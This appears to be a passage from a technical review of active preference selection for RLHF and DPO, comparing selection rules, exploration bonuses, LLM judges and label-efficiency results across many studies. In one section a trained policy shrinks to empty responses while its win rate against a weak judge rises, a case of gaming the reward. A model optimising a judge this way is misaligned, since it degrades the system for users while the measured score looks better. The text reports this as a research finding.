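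4. For the rest, let the ensemble label the pair it is most confident about.
5. Train the policy on both kinds of label, but train the ensemble only on the labeller's answers.

The last step prevents the ensemble from reinforcing its own mistakes. The table gives final win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an outside LLM judge compares the policy's responses with a fixed baseline's. Win rates are percentages adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets.

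| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.9 (64,000) | 8.8 (64,000) | 40.5 (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.5 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 38.9 (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2 (45,300) | 11.5 (45,300) | 44.4 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3 (31,500) | 11.7 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

On the eight-billion-parameter model, SEA matched online DPO's final score with 9,300 labels and AERO with 6,600, about a quarter and a sixth as many as online DPO used. Each result comes from a single run, and part of the reduction comes from extra labels that the ensembles supply. The lead over COPO is also uncertain on the smaller Llama model, and Singhal and colleagues had to adapt COPO to their setup.

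A better-controlled test compared AERO's choice of prompts with random choice, sending the same share of prompts to the labeller in both versions. Averaged over three runs, AERO's choice gave a higher win rate at every label budget that both versions reached. Both versions used ensemble labels, so the difference must come from which prompts the labeller saw. This supports choosing prompts by disagreement, although the test used only the smaller Llama model and a labeller that makes no random errors.

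AERO also discards pairs if the ensemble members, on average, predict that the outcome is close to a coin toss. Removing this filter had only a small effect, as expected with an error-free labeller, but the filter could matter more with human labellers.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project savings beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

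using different values of a and b for each method. The win rate is 50% at n = a. From there, every doubling of the labels multiplies the remaining distance to 100% by 2^(−b).

Write a₁ and b₁ for the information-directed method and a₀ and b₀ for offline training. The number of offline labels, m, that matches n information-directed labels satisfies

(m/a₀)^(b₀) = (n/a₁)^(b₁).

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the saving:

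m/n = constant × n^(k − 1), with k = b₁/b₀.

In the projection, the saving rises from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to a factor of 1,000 at a million, a hundredfold increase for fifty times as many labels. If the two exponents were equal, it would stay at 10. If k is the ratio of the information-directed exponent to the offline one, then 50^(k − 1) = 100, so k is about 2.2. The saving therefore grows slightly faster than the number of labels.

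A small error in that ratio would greatly change the projection. Starting from the same tenfold saving, a ratio of 1.8 gives a saving of about 230-fold at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 gives about 3,500-fold. Only 200,000 training prompts were available, so a million labels is at least five times beyond the data, and a billion offline labels is at least 5,000 times beyond it.

The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate, which may be impossible on some prompts. If the original model already gives a correct one-word answer, a new model can at best tie, which counts as 50%. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the highest possible win rate would be 95%. The true saving could be smaller than projected if offline training caught up after the information-directed method reached the ceiling. It could be larger if offline training levelled off at a lower win rate,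 because no number of offline labels would then be enough to match the information-directed method.

Even if the projection is right, it doesn't show that exploration becomes more valuable with scale. Offline labels are always for responses from the starting policy, which become less relevant as the trained policy moves away from it, so online updating alone could make the saving grow. Separating the two effects would require comparing the exponents for information-directed and online training, but the published extrapolation covers only information-directed and offline training. The Weekly Salt adds that all the results depend on one simulator and that real annotators might not produce the same scaling law.

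### Exploration bonuses and what they miss

A response that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts will be among sixteen samples only 1.6% of the time, so a selection rule can rarely pick it. Exploration bonuses are meant to make such responses more common. They apply optimism, the principle of treating an uncertain option as though it were as good as the data allow. Trying the option either turns up a good response or produces labels that should correct the estimate.

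XPO, VPO and SELM, three methods from 2024, bring this principle to RLHF by fitting the reward model to maximise

log-likelihood of the labels + α × the best value any policy could achieve.

Among reward models that explain the labels about equally well, the second term favours those under which the best policy has a high value. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so value needs a zero point, for which VPO uses the average reward of a fixed calibration policy.

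Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this approach can fail for a very long time. Their example has no prompts and only three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. Suppose the calibration policy always gives the good response, and the first comparison is between the two poor ones. Neither has yet been compared with the good response, so the optimistic fit gives at least one of them the highest possible reward and gives the good one zero. The policy then samples almost only the two poor responses. Comparing them with each other can't reveal that both are worse than the good one, so the mistake persists.

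If VPO starts from a policy that gives all three responses equal probability, there is at least a 16% chance that its policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable value for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. With r_max = 1, this is about 11,000 rounds for β = 0.1 and about 240 million for β = 0.05. Regret grows linearly during these rounds.

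The example treats the three rewards as unrelated, but a neural reward model might learn something from the two poor responses that also applies to the good one.

Li and Yan characterise XPO and SELM as always drawing one of the two responses from a fixed reference policy, which creates a different problem. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes a response with a reward of 0, and the system must choose between two others with rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the reference response more than 99.9% of the time, so these comparisons barely help to distinguish them. A direct comparison would favour the better one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that a shortfall persists here too, though the guaranteed amount is small (0.01, with a probability of at least 1/64).

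Their remedy lets the point of comparison improve along with the policy. In each round, the algorithm:

1. compares a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy;
2. refits the reward model with the optimistic term, using the current policy's average reward as the zero point;
3. updates the policy to suit the new reward model.

The policy favours responses that might be better than its predecessor's, and the queries test whether they are. After T rounds, the regret is at most of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range, and by a factor that depends on how far the reference policy disagrees with human preferences. The exponent is 0.505 when β = 0.02 and 0.67 when β = 1, both below 1, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Earlier bounds had an exponent of 0.5, but their constants grew exponentially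 with quantities such as r_max/β.

This is still far from a guarantee for chatbots, because even ten-word answers from a 1,000-word vocabulary allow 10³⁰ possible responses, and a polynomial in that number is enormous. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts for future work.

Earlier the same year, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, had removed the exponential dependence on the reward range. They trace it to the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve. When two responses have equal reward, an error of 0.005 in the estimated preference probability corresponds to a reward error of only 0.02. When one response's reward is higher by 5, the same error corresponds to about 0.75. To avoid comparisons with much weaker responses, their algorithm trains in stages and compares each stage's new responses with those of the previous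 stage's policy. Its bonus is based on the probability of beating the previous policy's responses instead of on the reward.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) raise a different objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*: the standard bonus may have no effect. DPO's implicit reward is β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the policy's probability for a response and π_ref is the reference model's. Substituting this reward turns the bonus into the logarithm of the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1. With penalties other than the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bonus can even favour responses that the reference model already writes often.

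This may seem to conflict with Li and Yan's example, in which the bonus has a large effect. The difference is the calibration policy. If the bonus subtracts that policy's average reward, the same substitution leaves

−β × the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the calibration policy's responses.

Maximising this lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses. This encourages new behaviour if those responses are familiar and mediocre, but in Li and Yan's example it drives the policy being trained away from the only good response.

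Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that make the reference model's common responses less likely. They apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't suppress preferred ones. They also show that the practical versions of XPO, VPO and SELM, which depart from the original theory, belong to this family. The measured gains are small:

| Bonus | Win rate, Mistral (%) | Win rate, Llama (%) |
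|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| New bonuses (three versions) | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The earlier bonuses lowered the win rate in three of six cases. The new ones raised it in every case, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, and led the policy to generate more responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) build a bonus from the comparisons collected so far. They argue that a policy can stop producing a kind of response after a few unfavourable labels and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method, DEPO, records which differences between responses past queries have covered and calculates an uncertainty b for each pair, much as *Active Preference Optimization for Sample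 Efficient RLHF* does. The bonus for a response is σ(x + b), where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and x is β ln(π/π_ref).

The strength of the bonus depends on the slope of that curve. If the policy has made a response much less likely, with x = −4, an uncertainty of 2 makes the upward push about six times as strong. At x = 0, the same uncertainty cuts the push by more than half. DEPO therefore mainly boosts responses that the policy has suppressed on little evidence. It outperformed the earlier bonuses in the team's experiments.

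## Thirty language models and an LLM judge

In most of the language-model experiments so far, a single model wrote all the responses to a prompt, so few were much better or worse than the rest. ActiveUltraFeedback (Melikidze et al., ICML 2026) chooses among responses from 30 models of very different ability. It is the broadest comparison of selection rules with an LLM as the labeller, and it tests the resulting data on both reward models and policies. Infomax and double Thompson sampling led to worse policies than random choice, while choosing pairs with an obvious winner led to much better ones.

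### From prompt to preference

The 30 open-weight models come from 12 families and have between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. In the main experiment they answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The system works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. All 30 models answer each prompt, under a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.
2. An ensemble of 20 small heads gives every response a predicted reward with an upper and a lower bound.
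3. The selection rule picks one pair of responses per prompt.
4. An LLM judge scores both responses, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.
5. The ensemble trains on the preferences collected so far.

The heads use the features of a frozen four-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Malik and colleagues measured that model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 75.5%, while the best reward model from the main experiment reached 62.9%. The selection method therefore relied on a better reward model than any it helped to train. A project in a specialist field or a language with little data, where labels cost most, might not have such a strong reward model to start from.

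The judge is Qwen3 235B, which is also one of the 30 models. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. Melikidze and colleagues calculate each rating by averaging the five digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it gives a 5 a probability of 60% and a 4 a probability of 40%, the rating is 4.6. This eliminated ties, which made up 14.7% of pairs when the judge wrote whole numbers. Letting the judge reason before answering made it less accurate, because it then usually put nearly all the probability on a single digit.

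Once the data is complete, the team trains a fresh reward model and a DPO policy on it. Both start from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The team tests the policy on school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction-following (IFEval), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general chat quality (AlpacaEval 2). It tests the reward model on RewardBench 2, whose responses come from 20 models and from human writers. Many of these answers are checked manually or automatically, so a reward model can't score well just by reproducing Qwen's preferences.

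### Results on the main prompts

Of the nine methods, MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. The original UltraFeedback method has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen pairs the answers of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B and, without using a judge, treats the larger model's answer as better.

The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting model averaged 0.506 on the four policy tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The last column is the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

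| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy (DPO) | Reward model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.5 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 | 0.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 | 0.9 |
| Random choice | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 | 1.0 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 3.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.6 |
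| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.6 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, infomax produced a worse policy than random choice and a reward model of about the same quality. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both.

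AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects the policy averages because scores changed much more on it than on the other tests. Without it, double reverse Thompson sampling gains 0.083 and random choice gains 0.036, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.081 to 0.047. DeltaQwen gains 0.077 and drops just behind double reverse Thompson sampling.

When the team reran two of the rules with five random seeds, the policies still gained more than twice as much as with random choice, averaging 0.114 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. But the reward models gained only 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random choice. DeltaUCB's drop from 0.339 is five times the standard deviation between reruns, so it is probably not due to chance. The reruns may have used the settings that worked best for policies.

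Tuning may also explain part of the original lead. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the team tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark it used to report results. Random choice had no such settings to tune. If all 12 combinations were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.025, as the reruns of double reverse Thompson sampling did, the best would beat the average by about 0.04 through luck alone.

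Even real differences between these reward models might not affect a policy trained with them. All except DeltaQwen's, which scores 39.0, have RewardBench 2 scores in the range where Malik and colleagues found that PPO training from the same Tulu model produced about equally good policies. The differences could still matter for picking the best of several responses, where the benchmark predicts performance better.

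### What the saved labels are worth

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by double reverse Thompson sampling or DeltaUCB were better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback method or by the older rules. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full dataset built without active selection.

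This would save money if people labelled the pairs, but not with a cheap LLM judge. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and so did scoring them all, which the team did in advance to make the comparison easier. In normal use, the judge would score only two responses per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours for the full set. If the 30 models use the same GPU time on average, selecting and labelling 10,000 pairs would take about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for 60,000 random pairs. If people labelled the pairs at $1 each, labelling 50,000 fewer would save $50,000.

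### Other prompts and other training methods

The pattern for policies was the same on three more sets, of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts. Infomax and double Thompson sampling gained 0.012 to 0.020, random choice gained 0.033 to 0.052, and the two large-gap rules gained 0.088 to 0.114. For reward models, infomax beat random choice by 0.021 and 0.031 on the two smaller sets and trailed it by 0.054 on the largest. Averaged over all four sets, infomax and random choice did equally well.

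Changing the training method had a larger effect. The team also trained policies with IPO, which is designed to maximise the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO, which adjusts for the length of each response. The table gives the average gains on the main prompts.

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
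| Random choice | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling had the highest gain with IPO and tied with the UltraFeedback method for the highest with SimPO. But its lead over random choice fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The standard deviation between SimPO runs was also 0.015, so the SimPO lead could be due to chance. With random pairs, switching from DPO to SimPO raised the average by 0.120, more than any selection rule added under DPO, although nearly all of the increase came from AlpacaEval 2. The large-gap rules still reached their best results with far fewer pairs.

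Training broke down when Infomax was used with IPO. The policy's mathematics score fell from 0.758 to almost zero, so this result doesn't measure how informative the pairs were.

### Why a large gap might help

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the DPO results to the difference in quality between the two responses in each pair. Double Thompson sampling found strong responses, as intended, but both responses in a pair were strong. The judge gave the preferred ones an average score of 4.86 and the rejected ones 4.58. With double reverse Thompson sampling, the preferred responses averaged nearly as high, at 4.75, but the rejected ones averaged only 1.97.

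Infomax had a different problem. It kept selecting small, older models because they occasionally wrote a good answer but often failed, which made their scores hard to predict. The large, recent models almost always scored close to 5, so the ensemble had little uncertainty about them. Infomax's preferred responses averaged only 3.67, which is consistent with Dwaracherla and colleagues' suspicion that it wastes labels on poor responses.

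DPO is poorly suited to pairs with close scores. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight. A pair whose judge scores differ by 0.01 therefore changes the policy as strongly as one whose scores differ by 3.

The large-gap rules are based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if it can already write better ones than either. Geng, Ivison and colleagues first tested this on a trivial skill, writing bold section headings. A Llama model with three billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, because the model learned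 to increase the number of headings and went far beyond the examples.

The same approach worked at a realistic scale. Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu model to prefer answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from one half its size. Tulu's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tulu's own preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging, gave 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, so model size was a good substitute for the judge.

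They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction, and its skill is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. If a better teacher has a cosine of 0.3 and a worse one 0.1, subtracting the worse direction from the better leaves 0.2 along the correct direction. This component is positive however weak both teachers are. The difference also contains errors, but with many dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the student's own errors, so a limited amount of training helps.

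A larger gap helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and found that performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. ActiveUltraFeedback shows a similar plateau at larger gaps, where MaxMin (gap 3.3) produced a slightly worse policy than DeltaQwen (1.6). In Geng and colleagues' experiments, pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than no training. They suspect that when both responses are much better than the policy's own, training against the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. Double Thompson sampling often selects such pairs.

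Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report further support in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500. Using a stronger model to generate the preferred solutions hardly affected mathematics scores but improved science and coding scores. One result fits less well: training the model to prefer wrong answers over correct ones also improved its mathematics slightly, so some of the gain from preference training doesn't depend on the preferences being correct.

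### How far the explanation goes

Melikidze and colleagues tested the contrast account most directly by changing the pool of models while keeping double reverse Thompson sampling as the rule. With all 30 models, the policy gained 0.112. With only the 15 largest, and so without weak models to supply bad answers, it gained 0.017, less than with random choice from the full pool. The 15 smallest gave a gain of 0.073, and a mixture of the five largest and five smallest gave 0.090.

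This also limits where the result applies. In online training, both responses come from the current policy, so the best and worst of 16 samples may be much closer in quality than answers from a 671-billion-parameter model and a half-billion-parameter one. Asghari and colleagues did not use such a pool of models, and their version of infomax beat random pairs.

Contrast explains the quality of the reward models less well. Infomax had half the gap of random choice, but its reward model was no worse. DeltaQwen had a larger gap than random choice and produced by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. Since DeltaQwen's preferred response always comes from the same model, a reward model can get every training pair right by recognising that model's style, which helps little when it scores answers from 20 other sources.

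The experiment is also a hard test for infomax because one model chooses the data and another learns from it. Information gain measures how much the ensemble would learn from an answer, and the ensemble already has the features of a trained reward model. The new reward model starts from Tulu and lacks much of what the ensemble has learned. Infomax can therefore pass over pairs whose answers the ensemble already predicts confidently, though the new model may benefit from training on them. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing the same reward model that had chosen the queries.

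The two winning rules also don't show that uncertainty helps, since they use it only to vary which strong and weak responses they pair. A rule that paired the highest and lowest predicted scores from a single reward model might have done as well, but it wasn't among the nine. The judge's answers may also add little information, even for pairs that are excellent training data for a policy, because a good reward model can usually predict the winner when the scores differ by almost three points. DeltaQwen doesn't use the judge's labels, and Singhal and colleagues used their ensemble to label the pairs it could predict confidently.

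### When the labeller is a language model

Information-gain rules avoid near-ties because they assume that labellers answer them almost at random. But the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback scores each response separately and without randomness, so it always gives the same answer for a given pair, even when the scores are 4.86 and 4.85. Its answers are also consistent with one another, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

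Near-ties are therefore informative in the technical sense, as with the error-free teacher in *B-Pref*, but the information is about the judge's scoring habits, which may not match what people want. Suppose the judge agrees with most people on 75% of a certain kind of pair, and the reward model gives each response an even chance of winning. The judge's answer then provides a full bit of information about the judge but, if its mistakes are unpredictable, only 0.19 bits about people. The uncertainty estimated from an ensemble trained on the judge's answers doesn't reflect this difference. It falls as the ensemble's members learn the judge's habits and agree more.

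Asking a judge the same question repeatedly reduces random errors but not fixed ones. If five people each have an independent 75% chance of being right, their majority is right 90% of the time, but five identical answers from one such judge are still right only 75% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that an LLM judge with some randomness agreed with itself on 86% of repeated trials, while different LLM judges agreed with each other on only 76%. It cites studies in which people agreed with each other 66% to 81% of the time. An LLM judge can therefore be as consistent as a group of people even though its verdicts depend heavily on which model is used.

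Using several LLMs helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a language task for which 100 people had labelled each item. The judges tended to be wrong on the same items. Kohli summarises this with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figures for human panels were 4.0 to 5.8. On preference pairs from the original RewardBench, the nine LLMs were worth 2.0 votes. They were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but fewer mistakes don't have to be independent ones.

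Human disagreement can also be worth keeping. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that active learning usually assumes one true label, although people can have good reasons to answer differently. If half of users prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, the reward model should learn a 50–50 split, but a single judge with fixed scores reports the same side's preference every time.

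Choosing near-ties can amplify a judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response. This reverses the winner only when the shorter response is better by less than 0.5, so all the errors are among close pairs, and a rule that seeks unpredictable answers selects mostly close pairs. Uy (2026) calls this "exposure" in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* and distinguishes it from the possibility that errors among close pairs do more damage than errors scattered at random. Repeated labelling can reduce exposure if the errors are random, but this judge would repeat the same ones.

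Du and colleagues measured the effect in their Chatbot Arena tests by estimating policy regret relative to a model of human preferences. Before any new labels, the regret was 8.9 thousandths. Labels for randomly chosen pairs reduced it to 4.9, but labels for the least predictable pairs raised it to 13.4, even though the training method was designed to correct for the judge's bias. D-optimal selection, which also accounts for how much the responses differ, reduced it to 2.5. The reward models' accuracy on held-out human choices varied much less, from 57.1% with the least predictable pairs to 58.2% with random or D-optimal pairs.

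## When random choice did as well

Random choice was the baseline in most of these experiments, and some rules failed to beat it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active preference learning (APL) in 27 combinations of policy, data and judge. Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of them, and APL took about 20 times as long per round. But APL relies on a point estimate and doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, so the result is only indirect evidence about information gain.

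### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed the rule for DPO. It needs no reward model beyond the policy's own implicit reward. In the version that Oh and colleagues tested, each round works as follows:

1. Sample responses to each prompt, estimate the entropy of the policy's output from their log-probabilities, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
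2. For each remaining prompt, compute the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses.
3. Send the labeller the pairs with the largest gaps, and train on the answers.

Entropy here measures how varied the policy's responses are, which is different from uncertainty about which response is better. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the user would like every poem equally. The estimate also sums over tokens, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers.

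The second step picks the pairs whose winner the policy predicts most confidently. Selecting by information gain would usually exclude these pairs. In the earlier example with four responses, comparing a good response with a poor one yields at most 0.02 bits.

Muldrew and colleagues were looking for confident mistakes, because DPO, like the loss for a reward model, gives surprising answers the most weight.

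However, the rule must be applied before the answer is known. A 95% prediction gets a weight of 0.95 if it is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. If a fraction e of such predictions are wrong, their average weight is 0.05 + 0.9e, which exceeds the 0.5 of an even pair only if the policy is wrong on more than half of them. Large gaps could still help for the reason based on Fisher information, since the two responses probably differ in substance.

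The original results were positive. Muldrew and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to complete film reviews and a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, each with about 800 million parameters. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table shows percentage win rates against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit, averaged over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random | Gap only | Entropy, then gap |
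|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

The selection rules hardly differed with the first 128 labels, because implicit rewards all start at zero and so there are no reward gaps to rank. Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the reward gap alone, since adding entropy required more computation without a consistent benefit. They left epistemic uncertainty to future work.

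### Twenty-seven comparisons

Oh and colleagues used newer models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets (Anthropic's harmlessness data, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback) and first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses. They then ran online DPO, generating new responses from the current policy and giving both rules the same labelling budget.

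In each experiment, the same judge labelled the pairs and decided the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, through the safety-oriented Beaver and the stronger Skywork, to three sizes of GPT-5. To check general ability, the team also measured the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Each figure is a mean of three runs.

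With the three reward models as judges, random choice won 11 comparisons and APL won 10. With GPT-5 judges, random choice won all six:

| Data | Policy | Judge | Random (%) | APL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
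| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

The average difference is 7.6 points. On UltraFeedback, APL left the policy about where it started. Oh and colleagues describe APL's benefit as negligible, but with the best judges, APL clearly did harm.

These results may miss an early benefit because they come from the end of training, after what appears to be about 10,000 labelled pairs. Muldrew and colleagues saw their largest lead at 256 pairs. A rule that only speeds up early learning would show no advantage over random choice by the end. That would explain a tie, but not the 19-point deficit on Qwen3-1.7B.

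### When the win rate rises and ability falls

A higher win rate didn't always mean a better policy. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, the average response in one run shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. With DeBERTa as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs reached a 98% win rate on harmlessness but lost 5.3 points on the benchmarks. When APL chose the pairs, it reached 97% and lost 2.1 points.

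APL's clearest advantage was on Gemma-2B with the harmlessness data. With random choice, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under Beaver and 12.35 under DeBERTa. With APL, it rose by 0.06 points under Beaver and fell by 0.39 under DeBERTa. The random runs had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which is consistent with one of three runs losing nearly 30 points and the other two losing little. Oh and colleagues suggest that APL may make training steadier in fragile settings, without making it more efficient.

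The full results make this less convincing. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, APL lost an average of 9.42 points on Llama-3.2-3B, while random choice gained 1.11. With Skywork as the judge, both rules lost more than 9 points on Gemma-2B and on Qwen3-1.7B. Random choice lost more than 9 points on average in six of the 27 settings, and APL did so in three. If each of these losses reflects a single collapsed run, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

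Any steadiness may also come from APL changing the policy less. When the policy's confident predictions are right, DPO gives APL's pairs small weights. That would limit both the damage from a bad judge and the benefit from a good one. The harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini fit this explanation, because APL had lower win rates on all three models but slightly better benchmark scores. Oh and colleagues didn't report how far each policy moved, which would test the explanation.

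### Is there anything left to choose?

Oh and colleagues offer two reasons for their result. Responses from the current policy are already informative, so a random sample of them provides a good training signal. Strong pretraining also means the policy needs little steering, so better selection can add little.

Their figures fit this explanation poorly. If almost any pairs would do, both rules should have given similar results, but on Qwen3-1.7B they ended up 19 points apart, so the choice of pairs mattered a good deal there and APL chose poor ones. The explanation is more plausible for Qwen2.5-7B, which improved only slightly even with random pairs. The team tested neither reason directly, since they didn't vary the amount of pretraining or compare the policy's own responses with those from another source.

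Liu and colleagues had already tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule in fully online training, on Pythia models of three sizes. The one-billion-parameter model learned much faster with the rule than with random choice, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model performed almost the same with either. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the error-free labeller, training with the rule progressed quickly at first and then fell behind training with random choice. Taken alone, these results support Oh and colleagues.

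But Liu and colleagues' ensemble method, SEA, beat random choice at all three model sizes, and it also used responses from the current policy. At one billion parameters, it did so even without the extra labels that its ensemble supplies. Pythia is an older family of models, but Asghari and colleagues' ensemble rule also beat random pairs in online training with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma policy. These results suggest that selecting among such responses can still help, so APL's failure is more likely due to its use of a point estimate than to the pool of responses.

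These results don't settle what happens in much larger models, because Oh and colleagues tested none above seven billion parameters. They tested only one active rule. They also didn't test the gap without the entropy step, so it is unclear which of the two caused the harm.

### A rule that measures what the labels have covered

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) got better results from a similar pool by changing the selection rule. It uses a confidence width that discounts directions earlier labels already cover. The width comes from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, but *ActiveDPO* replaces the fixed features with gradients of the implicit reward, which describe how each of the policy's weights affects that reward.

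The result estimates what the policy hasn't learned, although it leaves out label noise. The method updates the discount after every pick, so near-copies of a chosen pair become less likely to be picked. To keep the calculation manageable, Lin and colleagues use only the gradients of small adapters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

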